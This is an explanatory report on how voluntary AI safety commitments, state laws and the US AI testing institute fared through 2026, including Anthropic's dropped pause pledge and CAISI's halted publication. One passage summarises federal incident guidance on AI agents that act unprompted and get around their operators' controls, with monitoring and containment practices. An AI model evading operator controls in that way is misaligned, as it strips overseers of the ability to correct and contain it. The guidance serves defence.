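| Others | 2 (Denmark, Israel) | 1 (Luxembourg) |

France accounts for the whole increase in participants. It held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched a revised questionnaire that June. The new French participants include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. A South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory, reported in both years. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part.

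Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported to the OECD, and Cohere joined them in 2026. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not updated its report by the end of November 2026, although the OECD invites organisations to do so every year. Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers have not reported in either year.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed the first 20 reports. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and many organisations attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated content, but few organisations used them. Companies that serve consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders usually cannot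 read.

The OECD concluded that transparency was "becoming a norm, not an exception", which is a generous reading of self-reports from 20 organisations that volunteered. It also acknowledged that the reports were sometimes hard to compare, because the questionnaire was open to very different kinds of organisation. Several participants described a more modest and more believable benefit, saying that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

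Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty. A company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that did not report a similar one. But if nobody compares the reports, a company loses little by submitting a poor one. The OECD plans a second analysis, based on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Independent researchers can ask harder questions than those in a voluntary questionnaire. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

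The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

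| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels for AI content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 0 |
| Attacking models to find dangers | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
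| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The two averages for weight security differ because of Palantir. The lower figure counts it as a zero, while the detailed scores give it full marks by default because it did not appear to develop frontier models. The high score for watermarks has a similar weakness, because companies without models that generate audio or images automatically received full marks. The average among the eight companies with such models was about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

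As part of the weight security commitment, for example, the companies had promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it. To earn the point for this item, a company had to have published evidence that it restricted access to the weights themselves, so restrictions on data or code did not count. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met this standard. Anthropic scored zero because it had described tools for managing access but had not specifically said that the tools restricted access to weights. Amazon scored zero because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

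The study measures how much a company can publicly show it has done, which may be less than it has done. The companies had promised to restrict access to the weights but had not promised to publish proof, and only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting. The zeros for Amazon and Anthropic therefore don't show that either company let too many employees reach the weights.

Scoring only public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. A published description of a security measure does not prove that it works, or even that staff use it. Some commitments were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

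The scores also don show what the commitments achieved, because the companies might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommended that future codes require companies to report what they did for each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify. The auditors promised in the White House's September 2026 Joint Commitment could verify some of these reports if companies give them access to internal records.

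### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul Commitments are easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. That month, the watchdog group the Midas Project found that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

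Twenty companies had signed by the end of 2025, and 12 of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

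A company can publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Scores are low partly because that standard is demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But the researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which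 makes it hard to establish that a company has broken a commitment.

Companies also change their frameworks after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers and counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, who had to act, how firm the duty was, when it applied, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

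About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks grew overall. If those additions are counted as material changes, that share falls to slightly less than half. Both figures give a minor change the same weight as the loss of a central commitment.

Companies' published accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and gave no indication at all of 30%. Companies were less likely to be clear about weakened commitments than about improved ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, such as by doubling its recent pace. It removed the number but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

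Zhu used Claude models for much of the classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. The models' classifications agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had announced the change clearly. The finding about the direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than the percentage that went unannounced.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

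A company can withdraw a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did in the most important revision. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version without that commitment.

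Anthropic's old promise was always conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. They write that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever competitors do. Some stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

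Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing warning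 to governments because it was costly. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would attract much less attention.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceeded thresholds the company set. But no organization has the authority to decide whether Anthropic broke that promise, and an evaluator who compared the company's conduct only with its current policy would find no breach.

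In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the institute, and none scored higher than Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so the grades partly reflect how seriously the reviewers take that risk. The changes to the pledges are easier to check because readers can compare the old and new policies.

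### Can reputation alone sustain a code?

A simple model helps explain why a developer might break a code that it wants everyone to keep. Suppose two developers, A and B, have signed the same code. Each can keep it or break it, for example by skipping a long safety test to release an AI system sooner. The table shows each developer's payoff, with A's first.

| | B keeps the code | B breaks the code |
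|---|---|---|
| A keeps the code | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks the code | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps the code, company A gets 4 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the code, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gets one more point by breaking the code whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

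Now suppose that outsiders detect a breach with probability *p* and that a developer they catch loses *F*. The expected penalty is *pF*. If B keeps the code, A does better by keeping it too when:

$$3 > 4-pF, \qquad \text{or} \qquad pF>1$$

The condition is the same if B breaks the code, because 1 > 2 − *pF* also gives *pF* > 1. The chance of detection must exceed 25% with a penalty of 4 and 50% with a penalty of 2. If the penalty is 1 or less, even certain detection is not enough.

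Reputation alone can sustain a code only if bad publicity, lost customers and staff departures make *F* large enough. The Seoul Commitments offer a rough test. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, so *p* is close to 1, yet Mistral and Zhipu went more than a year past the deadline without publishing one. If they were deciding as the model assumes, the damage to their reputations mattered less to them than what they gained by not publishing. But 12 companies did publish, so reputation may be enough for some companies when a promise is easy to check.

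Promises about security are much harder to check. If outsiders detected only one breach in 20, the penalty would have to exceed 20, which is five times the highest payoff in the table. Bad publicity would do that much harm only to a company with an exceptionally valuable reputation. The claim that reputation alone can sustain a whole code therefore looks weak, because a code usually includes promises that outsiders cannot check.

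The model covers a single decision, but developers release models repeatedly and can respond to what others did last time. Suppose that each keeps the code until it detects a breach by the other, after which both break it permanently. Let *d* be the value a developer places on the next round compared with the present one. Even without a separate penalty, keeping the code is worthwhile if:

$$d \geq \frac{1}{1+p}$$

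For cooperation to hold, a developer must value the next round at least half as much as the present one if breaches are certain to be detected, and at least 80% as much if the chance of detection is 25%. Cooperation is therefore more fragile when breaches are hard to detect or when a developer thinks the next release could decide the whole race.

The model leaves out other things that matter. There are more than two frontier developers, and some have not signed the code. A developer may honestly disagree about what a vague promise requires, or an outsider may wrongly accuse it. Following the code can also bring benefits, such as attracting customers who want reliable safeguards. The payoffs do not include harm to the public, which may be the strongest reason to have a code.

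The model also doesn't include the option of rewriting the code, as Anthropic did with its own policy. Anthropic's argument resembles the case where A keeps the code, B breaks it, and A's payoff is only 1. A penalty for A alone would not help, because A could avoid it by withdrawing the promise. A rule that also binds B would make A less likely to fall behind by being careful.

### What changes when a promise becomes law

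A law can bind developers that never signed a code, and it can raise both the penalty for a breach and the chance of detecting one. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also publish information about each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and report regularly to California's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The public might never see the information in those reports.

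The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, far less than the EU's maximum fine. In the model, a single fine of that size would not deter a breach worth $10 million to a developer, even if detection were certain. Fines for several violations could add up, however, and a court case would also damage the company's reputation.

An early complaint shows why wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law set a low floor because a company could choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it did not violate the plan or lie about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing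 California's laws.

SB 53 may encourage companies to make vaguer promises because it holds each company to its own framework. The attorney general can enforce a precise threshold, but a company can use a phrase such as "where appropriate" as a defence. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and its voluntary policy can contain goals that go further.

The duty to justify changes also doesn't require a company to list them all. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they give no sign that it made changes easier to find. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change made the commitment stronger or weaker.

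New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation of the New York law can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Even if every company obeys the present law, a company with strict limits can still lose ground to a competitor that has chosen looser ones. Additional rules could address this weakness.

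## The US institute under two administrations

The Commerce Department set up the federal government's AI institute inside NIST, the national standards agency, and a president can reshape it without asking Congress. It lacks the protection of California's law on frontier models, which will bind developers under any governor until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down. The institute has been through one change of administration, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, and several reversals of policy under Trump.

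### Seven questions about durability

Durability is how much of an institution's substance survives such a change. Some parts may survive while others do not, so it helps to ask about seven things separately.

| | What to ask | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Does the body keep its title? | A title reveals little about the work |
| Mandate | Do ministers or secretaries still expect the same work? | Staff may do more, or less, than the official list |
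| Legal basis | Who can change or abolish the body, and how easily? | A law can protect an office without protecting its staff |
| Money | Does the budget keep up with the work? | The same sum buys less as tests become longer and more numerous |
| Staff | Do specialists and leaders stay, and whom do they answer to? | A steady headcount can hide a loss of experience |
| Access | Do companies still share models before release? | An agreement can survive while a company shares less |
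| Freedom to publish | Can the body report its findings without political permission? | Guidance may keep appearing after test results stop |

An institute's name is the weakest guide to whether its testing continues. A government could keep a respected name but dismiss all the specialists who can run tests, or rename an office to show voters that it has broken with its predecessor while the same people run the same tests. Staff and access matter most for testing. Outsiders need the institute to publish its work so they can learn what the testers found and judge how well they worked.

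Changes at the US institute after an election may have other causes. The models it tested in 2024 were far less capable than those of 2026, and any president might have wanted more testing, or more secrecy, as the dangers grew. A change within days of an inauguration is easier to attribute to the new president than one a year later. Britain's institute is also a rough comparison, because it has tested many of the same models under a different government.

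### The change of government

Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NIST to develop guidance and test methods for advanced AI, and the Commerce Department created the US AISI within NIST to do much of that work. By the end of 2024, the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, issued draft guidance on misuse, and tested models jointly with its British counterpart.

The institute stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Although Axios describes it as a creation of that order, the institute was also part of NIST, which allowed the new commerce secretary to keep it going.

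The institute's staff had less security. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. The same month, news reports that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires alarmed the institute's supporters. The institute was barely a year old, so it had many recent hires, who have weaker job protection in the US government. Axios reported that the institute changed significantly early in Trump's term, and observers expected it to shift from making AI safe to speeding up AI development.

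In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI kept much of the institute's safety work. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it was to develop security guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, and identify AI capabilities that might threaten national security through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

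In an internal list of announcements, NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would continue to operate within the agency. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a reaction from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. The group welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties and industry.

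Much of what followed fits that description. CAISI kept testing models, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it more tasks. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts 17 tasks for the centre in the plan and lists six technical teams in April 2026, including ones for cyber, agent security, and chemistry and biology. The page is unofficial and so a fairly weak source, but if its list is right, the centre had kept or rebuilt a broad range of expertise.

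The institute's 2024 reports were about American models, but CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, published between May and July 2026, were all about Chinese models. These assessments showed how far China was behind, but contained little about the risks of the American models that most people in the United States use.

### Mythos and the return to testing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to a limited group of companies and other organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. The White House began to reconsider its resistance to safety measures. Its Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies, cybersecurity firms and trade groups to discuss the risks of such models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials also considered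 requiring the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them.

A day after that report, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called the announcement a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

This change came under the same president, and the most important difference was in what the models could do. The centre had also completed more than 40 evaluations by then, so its staff must have kept testing while the White House showed little public interest in the subject. Without that staff, the government would have had to build a testing team after Mythos appeared.

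### Three directors in four months

The centre struggled to keep a director as demand for its work grew. In April the administration picked Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had recently left Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

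A director who has just left one of the companies he will test has a possible conflict of interest, but the Commerce Department could have considered this before it hired Burns, or kept him out of decisions about Anthropic's models. If it removed him because of the government's quarrel with Anthropic, other researchers from the company have reason to avoid the centre. That would be a serious loss, because few people outside the leading developers have worked on frontier models.

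Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A Commerce Department spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

The department said Fall had resigned, but in a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The centre still had no permanent director in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he has less time to recruit specialists or defend the centre in disputes between departments.

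The centre receives $10 million a year, the same as in 2024–25 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had agreements with two developers then and has agreements with five now. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company would benefit from a competent, predictable tester in Washington, but its request also suggests that developers do not see the centre mainly as a threat.

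### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an account of that report, describes the halt as a pause while the government implements the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

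The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The executive order also assigned classified cyber tests to other agencies, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not give the Journal a specific reason for the halt, but said that carrying out Trump's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort."

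CAISI did not fall silent. It published several documents after the reported instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | A Chinese model |
| October | Key practices for incidents in training and testing, with two other agencies | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks | Guidance |

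The first of these, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is a 21-page technical report that compares the Chinese model with American ones by name. It rates GLM-5.2 as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Two weeks later, the text of the Kimi K3 assessment referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

These reports show that the halt either was looser than the Journal's account suggested or had an exception for Chinese models. An exception would make political sense, since such reports can support American companies against foreign competitors. It would also make practical sense, because anyone can download GLM-5.2. Hiding the model's abilities would not stop attackers from using them, but a warning might help companies considering the model.

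By the autumn even these assessments had stopped appearing. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and NIST's list of AI news up to early December contains no assessment of a particular model after Kimi K3, although UK AISI published results for that model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Associated Press's description fits the centre's tests of particular models, but it is too broad if "research" includes guidance.

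The remaining guidance is substantial. The October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers AI agents that take significant actions without being told to and get around their operators' controls. The three agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring agents for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, and checking that an agent is properly contained before restarting it. They also ask companies to notify the government of incidents and share information with the public. CAISI's official mandate does not mention loss of control, so the staff's work in this area has gone further than the mandate suggests.

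NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Such guidance helps others test models well, but it does not include the government's findings from testing the latest American model or show whether that model's safeguards worked.

Security is a good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as how a model broke into a network or which jailbreak defeated its safeguards. But the centre could leave those details out and still publish a model's success rate on a simulated network, as UK AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. Developers also publish similar scores. The British and American governments faced much the same models but made different choices about what to publish, so more dangerous models do not fully explain why the US centre has not published such results.

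Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June to support the NSA's role in securing AI. He asked officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers build better tests, and that the centre had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek.

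Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". In a letter of 13 August, Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings in its latest evaluations. He also asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

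The words "as appropriate" allowed officials to withhold the findings, so the reported halt did not clearly break the plan. But it did reverse the administration's policy. Less than a year earlier, the White House had presented publication as part of competing with China.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers the new term because, as he said in December, "It's not artificial, it's super". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term.

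The order uses "superintelligence" much more broadly than researchers do, who usually reserve it for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order borrows the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an ordinary spam filter could count as "Super Intelligence" if it already counted as AI. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to send him a proposed law with a new definition. The order does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued.

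In October the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but kept the old terms in legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Contracts and laws that refer to artificial intelligence therefore apply as before.

The centre's mandate also changed little. The official description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely matches the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also looks for backdoors in foreign systems and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

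The last of these duties is in tension with the others. A testing body that finds a serious danger in an American model may give a foreign government a reason to regulate that model, yet the same staff are supposed to look for the danger and help resist the regulation. This tension existed before the institute was renamed, and the renaming did not resolve it.

### Answering to the White House

The centre's place in the government has changed more than its mandate. In April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the technology news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official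 told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

The Associated Press added in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress or the public to examine than a transfer, because staff can formally remain in the Commerce Department while taking instructions from elsewhere.

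The administration has a reasonable case for closer coordination. By October 2026 at least five parts of the government had a role in frontier AI: the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and the White House. Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported, and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Test results are of little use if the people who decide on a model get them only after its release. Some observers also told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

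Critics fear that political officials will alter or soften findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy. The centre has always belonged to a department whose head the president appoints, so it never had the independence that a court or central bank can have. Lutnick could have blocked a report without help from the White House.

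Distance from the president still offered some protection. Officials at NIST specialise in measurement, and a commerce secretary has many other things to supervise. Cairncross is much closer to the decisions that test results might reflect badly on. He helped order the halt to publication, and his office asked developers in September to withhold new models from UK AISI. The critics therefore base their concern on what the White House has already done with information about models, although neither decision changed a test result.

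Other agencies might not make up for a weaker centre. CISA is one of the three agencies in charge of the classified cyber tests, but it has lost a third of its workforce and almost all its top career staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The NSA has more expertise but keeps most of its work secret. The White House has also resisted outside scrutiny of the testing framework. It reached an agreement with a nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, in September after a freedom of information lawsuit. It later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

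### The missing statute

Congress could have made several of these changes harder by giving the institute a basis in law, and members of both parties tried to do so in 2024. In the Senate, Democrat Maria Cantwell, Republican Todd Young and colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the AI Safety Institute. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu backed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a centre at NIST with similar functions. The centre's proposed name already omitted "safety"; it was to be called the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

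Committees in both chambers approved the bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Trump took office the same month, free to keep, rename or close the institute. In their 2026 letters, Budd and Khanna requested explanations and changes, but the administration had no legal duty to comply.

The November 2026 elections did not directly change the centre's legal position. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire, so supporters of a statute will need to introduce one again. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans might support a duty to publish, especially if they thought the reports would help the US compete with China.

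A statute could define the centre's duties and require it to publish a summary of each test, with exceptions for dangerous details. It could also give the director a fixed term and specify when the president may remove him or her, though courts may limit how far Congress can restrict that power. Funding would remain a problem, because Congress usually decides each year how much an agency may spend.

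A statute would probably have kept the AI institute in existence and might have protected its reports, but it would not have guaranteed that Burns kept his job or that experienced testers wanted to stay. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, yet since Trump returned to office the agency has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader.

### Continuity or lost independence?

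One plausible reading of this history is that technical work has continued under a series of new labels. Another is that the centre has become more important to the government and lost much of its independence as a result. The answers to the seven questions differ between the change of government and the later reversals under Trump.

| | After the change of government, 2025 | Under the same president, 2026 |
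|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed | Changed again |
| Mandate | Testing kept, foreign competition added | Almost identical |
| Legal basis | Biden's order revoked, place in NIST kept | Still no statute |
| Money | Existing budget small | $10 million a year, as in 2024–25 |
| Staff | First director left | Two more directors left, White House control grew |
| Access | Existing agreements kept | Three more developers agreed |
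| Freedom to publish | Published assessments turned from American to Chinese models | No model assessments listed after July |

The continuity reading explains the first column well. The new administration changed the institute's name and some of its priorities, but the institute kept its host, its agreements and the core of its work. Trump did not close it in 2025, although some people had expected him to. The continuity reading also explains why the government could expand testing so quickly after Mythos.

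It fits 2026 less well. The centre can test more developers' models than ever, but it has lost its permanent leadership and, in practice, much of its ability to inform the public. These losses were the most serious damage to the centre, and they came more than a year after the election, under a president who had initially left it largely intact.

The centre's growing importance may have contributed to its loss of independence. Before Mythos, the White House had little reason to control a small office whose reports mostly interested specialists. Once the office could say whether an American model was dangerous enough to delay, its findings affected national security, relations with allies and some of the country's largest companies. The timing supports this explanation, though it isn't proof. Lutnick brought in the two White House officials in April, around the time of the alarm over Mythos,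 but the coordination problems the White House described may also have been real.

How much was lost depends on who needs the results. Officials with clearance may now receive better information than they did in 2024, from more companies, and the president may be paying more attention to it. Customers, independent researchers and foreign governments without access to those briefings receive less, and cannot check whether officials acted on a worrying result. If the centre published an assessment of a named American model, including findings the developer would have preferred to keep quiet, that would be strong evidence that it still had some independence.

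## Institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea under new leaders

Britain's institute has worked under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in 2023. Keir Starmer took office when Labour won the election of July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him two years later. The institute has tested many of the same models as the US centre, so comparing the two helps to separate the effects of new leaders from those of more capable models. Canada, Japan and South Korea have also changed leaders, but there is less evidence from those countries, and much of it dates from 2025 or earlier.

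### Seven questions applied to Britain

| | Sunak, 2023–24 | Starmer, 2024–26 | Burnham, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute from February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Mandate | Safety of advanced AI | More work on crime and national security, none on bias or free speech | Same, plus standards for the G20 to discuss |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, no statute | Same, despite a promised law | Same |
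| Money | £100 million at the start | £200 million in the last Spending Review, shared with cyber defence | A share of another £500 million |
| Staff | Recruits from leading developers | More than 100 technical staff | New directors, chief technology officer stepped back |
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary, and wide | Voluntary, interrupted and then restored |
| Freedom to publish | Most results went to government and companies | First broad public report in December 2025 | Results for named models, and a public warning to the prime minister |

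### Sunak's institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The idea predates the meeting, since the government had announced its AI taskforce a month earlier, in April. But the institute's founders had personal contact with the most important developers from the beginning.

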